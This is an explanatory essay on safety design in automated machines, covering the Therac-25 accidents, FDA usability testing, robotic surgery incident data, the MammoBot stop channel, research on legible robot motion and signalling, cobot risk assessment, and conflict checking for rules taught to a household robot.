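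The case against the P key is stronger. A full reset would have interrupted the operator's routine and given her a reason to find out what had gone wrong. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. The lower limit did not stop the operator at Tyler four months later, because she pressed P only once.

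Other improvements, such as a working intercom, would not have slowed the operator down at all. The console showed too small a dose because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors, and a plain warning that the dose was beyond their range would have been as quick to read as "Malfunction 54". Features that made it easier to proceed conflicted with safety, but making the machine easier to understand would have improved it. Even clear messages would have lost their effect if 40 harmless ones appeared in a day, so AECL also needed to reduce the number of faults.

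AECL first wrote to hospitals telling them to disable a convenience, the up-arrow key, by removing its cap and taping over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. AECL later planned to make error messages meaningful and to have all dose-related faults suspend treatment. It also planned to add hardware that would check the turntable's position and shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

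The hardware probably mattered most. Leveson and Turner call the interface "really a side issue", and the Therac-20 supports them. Its software contained the same error, but the error hurt nobody because independent circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, it only blew fuses whenever a new class of students started making unusual corrections at the console. Thirty years later, however, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

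### Testing a device on its users

To sell the Therac-25 in the United States, AECL only had to show that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. FDA now recommends that makers test a device with its users if a use error could cause serious harm. The international usability standard for this work is IEC 62366-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy, reports that European and British regulators widely accept the standard, and the Johner Institute lists it among those that FDA recognises.

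The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets out the agency's own version of the process. The agency revised this guidance in August 2026, mainly to bring its definitions closer to the international standards. The guidance's core expectations did not change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

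The maker first describes who will use the device, where, and with what training. Diabetes, for example, can leave the users of a device with poor eyesight or numb fingers. The maker then identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or skipped. FDA bases this choice on how severe the harm could be, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine. AECL had relied on probabilities, and its 1983 safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

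To find hazards, the maker breaks each task into steps, asks what could go wrong at each one, and looks for known problems with similar devices. It also runs formative tests, in which people try out unfinished designs and may think aloud. Regulators encourage but don't strictly require these tests, though Emergo by UL says a device rarely passes the final test without at least one round of them.

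The maker deals with hazards using the same three-step method as in factories, with design changes first and training last. One of the FDA's examples of a safer design is automating tasks that people tend to get wrong. Bainbridge's argument is a reason for caution here, since someone still has to notice when the automation fails.

The last step is a validation test of the finished device. People who represent the real users perform every critical task in realistic conditions, without help and without thinking aloud. The maker's employees normally cannot take part. If users would receive training, the participants receive it too, then wait at least an hour, or sometimes days, to give them time to forget some of it. Observers record errors and close calls, and interview the participants afterwards.

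In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants begin flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Two others avoid the error but say the screen confused them. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again. Promising more training or a clearer manual would not be enough without new test data showing that they work.

FDA says it is mainly concerned with whether a device is safe and effective, not with maximising ease of use, efficiency or satisfaction. Speed counts only where it is medically important, as with a defibrillator. A shortcut like the Therac-25's return key would therefore count for little in the test.

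### What fifteen people can reveal

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, or at least 30 for a device used by both nurses and patients. It bases this number on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 found 97 percent of the known problems on average, and never less than 90 percent. Samples of five found 86 percent on average, but one found only 55 percent. These percentages exclude any problem that none of the 60 people encountered.

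Rare errors are much harder to find. If each participant has a probability p of making a particular error, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants | With 30 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 3% |

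A maker would need 299 participants for a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that one user in a hundred makes. Even if all 15 participants perform a task perfectly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18 percent. FDA uses the test to find weaknesses in the design and learn what causes them, not to measure error rates. A single error can be enough to reveal a weakness and its cause.

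The machine at Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. A validation test with fifteen newly trained operators would almost certainly have missed the bug, since they would have typed too slowly to trigger it. They would probably have complained about "Malfunction 54", but they might not have pressed P so readily. Because that habit develops over weeks of harmless faults, and many people in a short test would stop and ask, a validation test is better at finding confusion than complacency.

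Since August 2026, the FDA has applied new guidance on which test results makers should submit. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that a maker may argue that results from a final test are unnecessary, based on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing risk controls. But a good history can be misleading, since the Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25 and injured nobody only because its hardware blocked the beam.

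### The surgeon's console and the bedside team

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table and moves a pair of hand controls. The robot's arms repeat these movements with small instruments inside the patient. The surgeon watches a magnified image and controls the arms throughout, so there is little risk of the inattention that Bainbridge described.

But like the Therac-25's operator, the surgeon is separated from the patient. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review by Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), reports that this may delay the discovery of bleeding or a pierced organ. The separation also makes it harder to communicate with the bedside team, who change the instruments and respond to emergencies. Only one model, released in 2024, lets the surgeon feel how hard an instrument is pulling on tissue. The console can still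 make the surgeon's own work easier. In a comparison cited by the review, mental workload was lower with a robot than in keyhole surgery by hand, at 32 against 46 on a standard questionnaire.

If a blood vessel bleeds badly, the surgeon may have to open up the patient, so the safe state is a robot that is clear of the patient. A motionless robot can still endanger the patient by being in the way. After an emergency stop, the arms are still attached to tubes that pass through the patient's skin, with instruments inside them. The bedside team has to withdraw the instruments, detach the arms and move the robot away, which is called emergency undocking. Meanwhile, the surgeon has to leave the console and put on sterile clothing.

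Keenan and colleagues recommend checklists that cover how to set up the robot, inspect its instruments and switch to surgery without it in an emergency. Undocking is also hard to test for usability. Fifteen surgeons and fifteen nurses might each do their tasks well, but a delay between the surgeon's order and the team's response would show up only if they were tested together.

### What the incident reports count

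*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) gives the most comprehensive figures on robotic surgery incidents. The researchers used a program to search more than 2.9 million records in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of incidents in which a medical device may have played a part. The program extracted the type of operation, the malfunction and the consequences from each relevant report, and they checked the results by hand.

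"Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery: A Retrospective Study of 14 Years of FDA Data" covers 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States in that period, or about six reports for every thousand operations. In 14.7 percent of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in 8.6 percent an instrument moved or switched on unintentionally. Surgical teams interrupted 1,104 operations to restart the robot, continue without it or postpone the procedure.

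From 2007, reported deaths and injuries stayed steady at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Total reports rose to about 1,000 per 100,000 in 2013, so most of the increase was in malfunctions that harmed nobody. The counts don't show whether the robots became less reliable or the company started reporting more of their faults.

About 2 percent of the reports were voluntary, and manufacturers and distributors filed the rest. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because many incidents go unreported and the manufacturer's figures for the number of operations may be too high. In the 1980s, the FDA learned of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals, according to a US government study cited by Leveson and Turner. Since 1990, the law has required hospitals to report incidents as well.

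The database cannot show whether robotic surgery is safer than other surgery, and the robot did not necessarily cause every reported death. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 50 injuries and deaths in gynaecology, which classed 65 percent as not directly related to the robot, 21 percent as operator error and 14 percent as technical failure.

More recent reports on hip-replacement robots also mostly describe technical faults. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 incidents in MAUDE from 2017 to 2021, of which 56 percent were hardware failures during the operation. However, Keenan and colleagues examined 61 American malpractice lawsuits and concluded that most concerned human error, not malfunction.

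The difference may reflect who files the complaint more than what goes wrong, since manufacturers report faulty devices and patients sue surgeons. Neither source is good for identifying errors that a better design would have prevented. In one case in the review, a robot arm moved spontaneously and cut a patient's liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and the parties settled for $700,000.

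### A stop request that does not depend on the screen

MammoBot is a two-armed research robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients in position because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the planned procedure with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives before any clinical use.

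At each step, they asked what would happen if the robot did not act, acted without a valid trigger, acted too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They then looked for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, using a method that Leveson developed for accidents in which every component works as intended. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or misunderstanding what the robot was doing. For example, a radiographer might approve a movement before the patient was steady, or a patient might move before the arms had withdrawn.

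The original design required the robot to stop immediately if the radiographer or patient asked. After the analysis, Stefanakos and colleagues added that nothing may bypass a stop request, that it must apply to the whole system, and that it must travel through a high-priority channel "independent of UI state". The UI (user interface) state is whatever the screen is showing or waiting for. If the patient says "stop" while the screen is waiting for the radiographer to confirm the patient's posture, the arms must stop without waiting for the confirmation.

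On the Therac-25, the effect of some keys depended on the state of the interface. Operators normally used the down and right arrow keys for editing, but in January 1987 AECL warned users that these keys would start the exposure if pressed after typing the command to turn on the beam and before confirming it.

A separate channel for stop requests is especially important for MammoBot because the other new requirements hold ordinary commands until safety conditions are met. The X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. If stop requests had to pass the same checks, the safeguards could keep the robot moving. A spoken request also depends on a microphone and speech recognition, so the design includes hardware emergency stops that disable the arms independently.

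No single action by a user may start a movement or an X-ray, and after any interruption the robot must check the patient's posture and readiness again. These rules prevent the one-key resumption that the Therac-25's P key allowed, but radiographers could also come to confirm the extra prompts out of habit. A radiographer could see the same prompts many times a day, whereas a patient may meet the robot only once every three years. Stefanakos and colleagues plan usability studies, which would need to last long enough to show whether radiographers still read the prompts once they are used to them.

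## Experiments on robot movement that people can read

Radiographers using MammoBot follow the procedure through on-screen prompts, but people who share a table or corridor with a robot usually watch the robot itself. Researchers have therefore tried to design movement that lets people tell early where a robot is going, giving them more time to step aside or stop it.

### Predictable and legible movement

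*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. A robot's movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement so far. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else will read the text, but in a diary they use their everyday handwriting, which a friend who opened it would expect to see.

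The mathematics starts from a finding in psychology that people expect others, including robots, to pursue their goals efficiently. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and the observer expects the cheapest one. The predictability score is

predictability = exp(−C)

so each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

Legibility requires the opposite inference, from the movement to the goal. The model uses Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of seeing this movement if the robot wants a certain cup into the probability that it wants that cup, given this movement. For each possible goal G,

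P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V(here, G) − V(start, G)])

Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved, and V is the lowest possible cost of a path from a given point to the goal. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching G along the observed path instead of directly. A goal becomes unlikely if the observed movement would be a long detour on the way to it. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

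The legibility score averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This gives early moments the most weight, because any path makes the goal obvious by the end.

### Two cups side by side

In a simple example, two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the point midway between them. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, but an observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely targets. Each 5 centimetres of path adds one unit of penalty. The hand can go straight to the cup, or it can swing out to 15 centimetres right of the centre line and then curve back. It moves forward at the same steady rate on both paths.

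| Distance moved towards the cups | Belief in the right-hand cup, straight reach | Belief in the right-hand cup, exaggerated reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 58% | 77% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 96% |
| 40 cm | 98% | 98% |

With weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the five rows, the straight reach has a legibility of 0.60 and the exaggerated reach has 0.71. An observer who acts once they are 90 percent sure can act halfway through the exaggerated reach, but only after the three-quarter mark of the straight one.

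The exaggerated path is about 46.5 centimetres long instead of 41.2, which cuts its predictability score to roughly a third. Legibility and predictability conflict here because the early part of the most efficient path to one cup is also an efficient way to start towards the other. If the cups stood far apart, a straight reach would soon make the target clear too. With three cups in a row, the most legible way to reach the middle one is straight ahead, because any swing would suggest one of its neighbours.

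Dragan and Srinivasa also show that a planner optimized for legibility may move the arm closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, if that helps show which goal the arm is moving toward. When the obstacle could be part of a person's body, the planner needs a separate minimum distance that it must keep even if moving closer would make the motion more legible.

### Small effects and too much exaggeration

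To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. The participants watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head was out of the picture reached for one of two nearby objects. The path was either more predictable or more legible. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

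The predictable path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the guessing task, the legible path scored 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73. Earlier correct answers earned higher scores, and wrong answers earned zero. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were small, with the choice of path explaining about 2 percent of the variation in scores. A large effect would have been surprising, because HERB's two paths had similar calculated legibility scores, 0.67 and 0.63.

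HERB's direct reach did not match people's expectations any better than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas need a cost C that reflects what the observer expects, but these observers did not share one.

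The model also goes wrong when a robot exaggerates its movement too much. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever cup the robot is reaching for, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled. If the hand in the example had swung a metre to the right by the halfway point, the model would still give the right-hand cup a 98 percent probability, but a person might conclude that the robot was broken or had some other goal.

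Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore put an upper limit on a path's cost. They tested seven versions of the dot's path on 297 people, ranging from a direct path to one with a very loose limit of 320 units. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40, then levelled off instead of falling as they had predicted. However, most people who saw the wilder paths stopped the video near the beginning, so their answers gave little evidence about the middle of those paths.

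The researchers then showed 90 more people half of the movement. These viewers were right more often, and more confident, when the limit was 40 than when they saw the direct path or the wildest one. Those who saw the wildest path were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

### Working and walking beside a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) studied people who had to act on what they inferred from a robot's movement, unlike people watching a video, who have nothing else to do. Eighteen participants prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with three kinds of movement: legible, predictable, and "functional", which reached the cup without hitting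 anything but could twist on the way. The functional paths were the least legible of a small set that the planner produced, so they show how confusing such a planner can be rather than its usual performance.

When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one in a third less time with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. There was no difference when the cups stood far apart. Faster identification did not reliably shorten the whole task, because some participants guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check. Participants rated the two kinds of movement as equally safe, although 12 of the 18 liked the legible one best.

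Participants tended to rate the legible movement as more predictable too, and some called the direct reach inefficient. When 16 people online judged the same movements without having to guess a goal, they chose the direct reach as the one they had expected about 70 percent of the time. People who find a movement helpful seem to believe later that they expected it, which is a reason to be careful with questionnaires about understanding.

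People who meet a robot in a corridor need to know which side it will pass on, and its destination hardly matters to them. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide corridor while a wheeled robot came the other way. They measured how early the person and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, counting back from the moment the two were closest.

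The three programs that steered the robot early towards one side made its passing side clear 1.2 to 1.6 seconds ahead, compared with 0.28 seconds for a program with no signalling and only 0.08 seconds for one designed to make the robot's destination clear. In a corridor, a straight line to the far end is the most predictable path and the one that shows the destination most clearly, but it doesn't show which side the robot will pass on. At the speeds in the study, the difference between the best program and the one without signalling amounts to almost two metres of approach.

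Part of this benefit may come from the robot getting out of the way, since steering to one side clears a path as well as signalling a choice. Goyal and colleagues partly address this with a program that chose its side at random, and so often broke the usual passing convention, but still did better than no signalling. However, they added the timing measure after the experiment, and participants did not report being able to tell sooner where the robot was going.

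Another 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two signalling programs tested with them still settled the passing side 1.8 and 2.4 seconds ahead, compared with 0.8 seconds without signalling. The model represents distraction by dividing every cost by a number, λ, which grows as attention falls. Raising λ from 5 to 20 centimetres in the example with the cups lowers belief in the right-hand cup at the halfway point to 64 percent for the exaggerated reach and 55 percent for the straight one. A distracted person therefore needs a stronger signal to reach the same confidence.

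Legible movement can also help someone who is steering the robot. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot predicted the user's goal and helped steer towards it. When the robot's movement showed users its prediction, their average rating for intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25, and their effort fell by 27 percent because they stopped correcting the robot when its prediction was already right, but the task took 12 percent longer.

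None of these results is about injuries. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists the benefits that earlier studies found. They include conveying the robot's goal and drawing better feedback from people, but the rest are mostly feelings such as perceived safety, comfort and trust. People can have these feelings even beside a dangerous machine. In the tea experiment, people kept working next to the erratic arm, and the researchers suspected that the laboratory setting had led them to overtrust it. The corridor robot moved at only a third of a metre per second, so a pedestrian could dodge it even after guessing wrong.

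One reply is that researchers cannot let robots hit people to find out which movements prevent collisions, and that guessing correctly sooner gives people more time for every later step, including pressing the stop button. There is also some evidence from virtual reality. In *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, people collided less often with a simulated robot arm when extra signals warned them of hazards. The researchers expect a smaller difference with a real arm, partly because people in virtual reality cannot feel contact and may not have noticed minor collisions.

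### Lights, speech and headsets

Movement is only one way to signal what a robot will do. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot and predicted its next action by choosing from six answers. The table gives approximate results.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
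| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text on the robot | 88% |

The high scores for text and speech are unsurprising because both named the action, with phrases such as "turning left". People who saw no signal did no better than chance but still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, which is worrying because someone who confidently misreads a robot has little reason to stop it. Those who saw body movement were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at 4.2.

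Robot signals are also harder to understand in person than on video. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) ran the same test with 97 people online and 139 visitors to a Munich museum. A wheeled robot signalled its intentions either with coloured lights or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. On average, people interpreted 65 percent of the messages correctly online and 35 percent in the museum, where there was more noise and many had a poor viewing angle. Unlike passers-by, the museum visitors had been asked to watch the robot. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their own video results may be too favourable.

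The best signal depended on the message. Only 33 percent of participants recognised a sweeping yellow light as a turn signal, although it imitated a car's indicator, while 77 percent understood the humanoid. Red flashing lights worked much better as an error signal, with 77 percent understanding them and 91 percent understanding the humanoid. When an obstacle blocked the robot's path, 77 percent took the red lights to mean an error, but only 54 percent understood the humanoid that way, and this fell to 28 percent when it did not speak. Schreiter and colleagues recommend simple lights to show the robot's condition and a combination of speech and gesture to show where it is about to go.

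An augmented-reality headset can show a robot arm's whole planned path before the arm moves. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), 32 people judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. They either wore a headset that showed a virtual arm tracing the path in front of them, looked at the plan on an ordinary screen, or watched the real arm and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. A later version of the study found that the headset improved accuracy by 15 percent and cut time by 38 percent compared with the next best display.

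That test comes closer to measuring safety than a comfort rating does. A headset helps only the person wearing it, whereas bystanders can also see a path projected onto the floor. People can mistake either kind of display for a protective device. *Augmented Reality for Human–Robot Collaboration and Cooperation in Industrial Applications*, a review of factory uses, describes some systems that show a green zone where the worker is safe and a red zone where the robot will move. The display does not stop the robot when a worker steps into the red zone, so a separate certified system has to protect the worker.

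### What a human-like body leads people to expect

A humanoid seems to need fewer displays because people already know how to read a body. Liu and colleagues say that people should be able to interpret a humanoid's posture, gaze and way of approaching, but that it does not need a realistic face. They recommend a movable neck so the robot can glance at something without turning its torso.

However, a robot's glance means less than a person's. When a driver looks at a pedestrian, the pedestrian usually assumes the driver has seen them. But a humanoid's cameras may point at someone without its software recognising a person, and a robot with cameras all round may detect someone while facing the other way. Turning the head can also make the robot clumsier. Liu and colleagues note that many current programs for handling objects fail when the camera's viewpoint differs from the one in their training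 data.

People also attribute knowledge to robots that look nothing like humans. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched robots learning tasks by trial and error, and explained the behaviour with remarks such as "it has learned what furniture is". They could tell which robot was learning faster at each stage. But someone who thinks a robot understands furniture will expect it to cope with a new chair, when it may have learned only to avoid one particular sofa.

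In the museum, pointing and speech conveyed a turn far better than lights did, which supports human-like design. The familiar form helps as long as each gesture reliably means what people take it to mean, so a robot should not nod if it has not understood the instruction. It is less clear how well this works on a full-sized humanoid. Liu and colleagues' own experiment assesses a control algorithm against Fitts' law and does not test whether onlookers can read the robot. The video study with HERB suggests some caution, because the legible path helped less when a human arm made the reach. Dragan and Srinivasa think people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a small deviation lowers their confidence. A humanoid might have to stay closer to the expected path for the same reason.

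### When the explanation and the behaviour come apart

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from a stated goal, so it can compute a path that reveals it. Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a program trained on examples or by trial and error to turn camera images into movements. Such a policy may contain no stated goal that an engineer could look up.

Legibility can still be part of the training. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a learned planner that gradually refines random noise into a usable path, with adjustable expressiveness. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier planner of this type for not accounting for how ambiguous the scene was and for needing someone to tune the amount of exaggeration by hand. In the tea experiment, exaggeration did not help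 when the cups were far apart.

Spoken explanations are more troublesome because one program may produce the words while another moves the arm, so the words can be fluent but wrong. This matters more because European law will soon require some machines to communicate their planned actions. Experiments on signals rarely test for such errors, since the researchers usually make sure that the signals are true. In the museum, a person with a handheld controller steered the robot and triggered its announcements. When Cohen and colleagues deliberately made signals contradict each other, for example by showing "turning right" as the robot leaned left, people's trust fell only slightly.

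*CoRI* (2025) is a system that describes a robot's planned movements aloud. Its developers compared it with scripted phrases and with silence in a study of 16 people. Their questionnaire asked separately whether participants understood what the robot was going to do and whether its actions matched its words. A fluent but false explanation could do well on the first question, but it would do badly on the second only if people noticed the mismatch.

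Another remedy is to produce the explanation and the action together. *GreenWAM* (2026) is a model that predicts a short video of what will happen along with each group of movements. In one failed run in a familiar simulated scene, the robot put blocks in the wrong order, as the video had predicted. A supervisor who saw the video in time could have stopped the robot. In a failed run in an unfamiliar scene, with a different background, clutter and lighting, the video did not match what the robot did.

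*Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested whether such videos make an approaching error easier to identify than it is from the scene and the planned actions alone. The researchers found no measurable benefit, but they had replaced the planned human judges with two AI models whose labels proved unreliable, so the question remains open.

A robot could also compare each predicted picture with what its camera then records, and stop when the two diverge. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot move more predictably as its uncertainty grows, and that it give way or ask for clarification when movement alone cannot make its intention clear. This requires a reliable measure of the robot's own uncertainty, especially in unfamiliar scenes like the one where GreenWAM's prediction failed.

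## Robots programmed by the people who use them

In most of those experiments, researchers had decided beforehand what the robot would do. With other robots, the people working beside them decide. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are factory arms that share a workspace with people, usually without a fence, and their makers promise that a worker with no background in robotics can program them. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) links the growing use of cobots to how quickly a factory can set one up and move it to another job.

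Workers often teach a cobot by hand, pushing the arm from point to point while its motors carry its weight. This prevents the mix-ups between left and right that OSHA describes.

### A safe arm and a safe application

A cobot relies on limits to its force and speed instead of a fence. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 restricts how hard a robot may press on or strike each part of a person's body. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that the 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard also covers cobots.

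The specification distinguishes a robot from a robot system. Bressler (2021), in *Are Collaborative Robots Really Safe and Easy to Use?*, explains that the robot is only the arm and its controller. With its force limits, rounded edges and covered joints, it counts as harmless, but it can only move around. The robot system includes the gripper, the part it holds and everything else the job needs, and the system's safety depends on the job.

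Bressler, an engineer at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, gives the example of a cobot with a knife. If its force control were sensitive enough to protect a worker from the blade, the robot couldn't cut anything. So it needs a guard, which removes most of the advantage of using a cobot. A cobot working a deep fryer can bump into people harmlessly but might drip hot oil on them. It may not need a fence, though, because it can hold the basket over the fryer until the oil has drained.

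Some hazards arise when the robot and the worker pass a part between them. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Lesage analysed a cobot that takes parts from a worker. Lesage used the same method that Stefanakos and colleagues applied to MammoBot. The cobot might grab a part before the worker has let go, or release it before it is secure. The part might be too heavy or slippery, or the robot's settings might assume a different type of part. A new worker might misread the robot's cues because nobody had noticed that the worker needed training.

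### A five-minute change

Suppose a cobot moves plastic caps from a tray to a box. Its gripper ends in rounded pads with a contact area of 5 square centimetres, and the arm stops if it meets a force of 100 newtons. A hand caught by a pad therefore feels a pressure of at most 20 newtons per square centimetre. The engineer who assessed the risks measured this pressure and found it acceptable.

One afternoon the caps arrive in a narrower tray, and a worker fits thin metal fingers with tips of 0.2 square centimetres. The arm still stops at 100 newtons, but the pressure can now reach 500 newtons per square centimetre, 25 times as much as before. The worker then pushes the arm to a new position so that it comes down beside the bench's steel frame. The old path was over an open table, where the arm would have pushed a hand aside, but now it can trap the hand against the frame and may keep it trapped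 even after stopping.

The new fingers may also be heavier. Many cobots detect contact by subtracting the gripper's stored weight from the forces they measure. If nobody updates that weight, the arm may detect contact too late.

All this takes a few minutes, and the change looks successful because the robot does the new job well. But the risk assessment was written for blunt pads above an open table. Lesage notes that engineers have to refine such an analysis as they add components and change assumptions, but the worker has probably never seen those assumptions. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracing is weak here because the worker decides what the robot does while someone else understands what makes it safe.

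A factory could let workers make changes only within limits that an engineer has already assessed. The controller might accept three approved grippers, block saving points near the frame, and require a password to change the force limit. This makes the robot slightly less convenient to use, but the worker can still adapt it to a new tray in minutes.

Bressler says that it is easy to operate cobots and make them perform basic movements, but that turning those movements into useful work takes about as much engineering as with any other robot. If a fryer basket's handle is slightly bent, for instance, the robot might fail to pick it up, let the food burn and put a second basket on top of it.

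### Teaching a robot in a suburban house

A household has no safety engineer to check a robot's new behaviour. In *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could do some of the checking. They worked in a three-bedroom house near the University of Hertfordshire, with more than 60 sensors that detected events such as the fridge door being open or someone sitting on the sofa. The robot was a Care-O-bot 3, a mobile machine with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice.

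Each behaviour was a rule with conditions and actions. The user first chose what the robot should do, such as going to the kitchen and asking about tea, and then chose when. The screen showed the whole rule for review, and the user accepted it by pressing a button labelled "make me do this from now on".

When two rules apply at once, the robot follows the one with the higher priority. If the priorities are equal, it follows whichever rule the database returns first, and that order can vary. In one example, an existing rule with a priority of 30 sends the robot to the kitchen whenever the fridge door is open. The user adds a rule with a priority of 10 that sends the robot to the sofa to tell whoever is there if the fridge door is open and someone is on the sofa. The new rule never runs, because whenever its conditions are met, the older rule also applies and has the higher priority.

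The checking software looks for this pattern. If P(b) is the set of conditions in rule b, and π(b) is its priority, then rule b₁ overrides rule b₂ when

P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) > π(b₂)

The sign ⊆ means that every condition in b₁ is also in b₂. The software distinguishes four kinds of conflict.

| Overlap between the rules | b₁ has higher priority | Priorities are equal |
|---|---|---|
| b₂ includes all of b₁'s conditions | b₁ overrides b₂, which never runs | b₁ interferes with b₂, which might never run |
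| b₁ includes all of b₂'s conditions | b₁ potentially overrides b₂, which gives way whenever b₁'s extra conditions hold | b₁ potentially interferes with b₂, which might give way when they hold |

Comparing the rules takes less than a second. In earlier work, the researchers used model checkers, programs that search through all the states a system can reach. These find more problems, but the results are hard to explain to non-programmers. The simpler software shows the user one conflict at a time, starting with the most serious kind, and lists the conditions that cause it. The user can change a rule, delete it or ignore the warning.

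### What twenty people taught it

The twenty participants were between 26 and 69 years old. Each played a newly hired technician at an invented company, complete with a white laboratory coat. After practising on three simple behaviours, they set up the robot for "Ethel", an imaginary older woman living in the house. They had four tasks:

1. If the kettle or microwave is on, or the fridge door is open, go to the kitchen and raise the tray.
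2. If Ethel is sitting on the sofa, go to the sofa.
3. If the kettle is on, ask whether she is making tea and go to the sofa.
4. If the fridge door is open, say so.

The third and fourth tasks each shared a condition with the first. All the new rules had the same priority, so when the kettle came on, the robot might only go to the kitchen or only ask about tea.

Ten participants had the conflict warnings on for the first three tasks and off for the fourth, and the other ten had the reverse. Everyone tested their rules on the real robot. Those without warnings discovered a conflict only when the robot failed to do what they had just taught it, and could then try to fix it. All participants filled in a questionnaire after the third and fourth tasks.

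| Average rating | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ease of use, out of 100 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| The system helped me resolve inconsistencies in the instructions, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| The system helped me understand how behaviours can interfere, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 4.45 |

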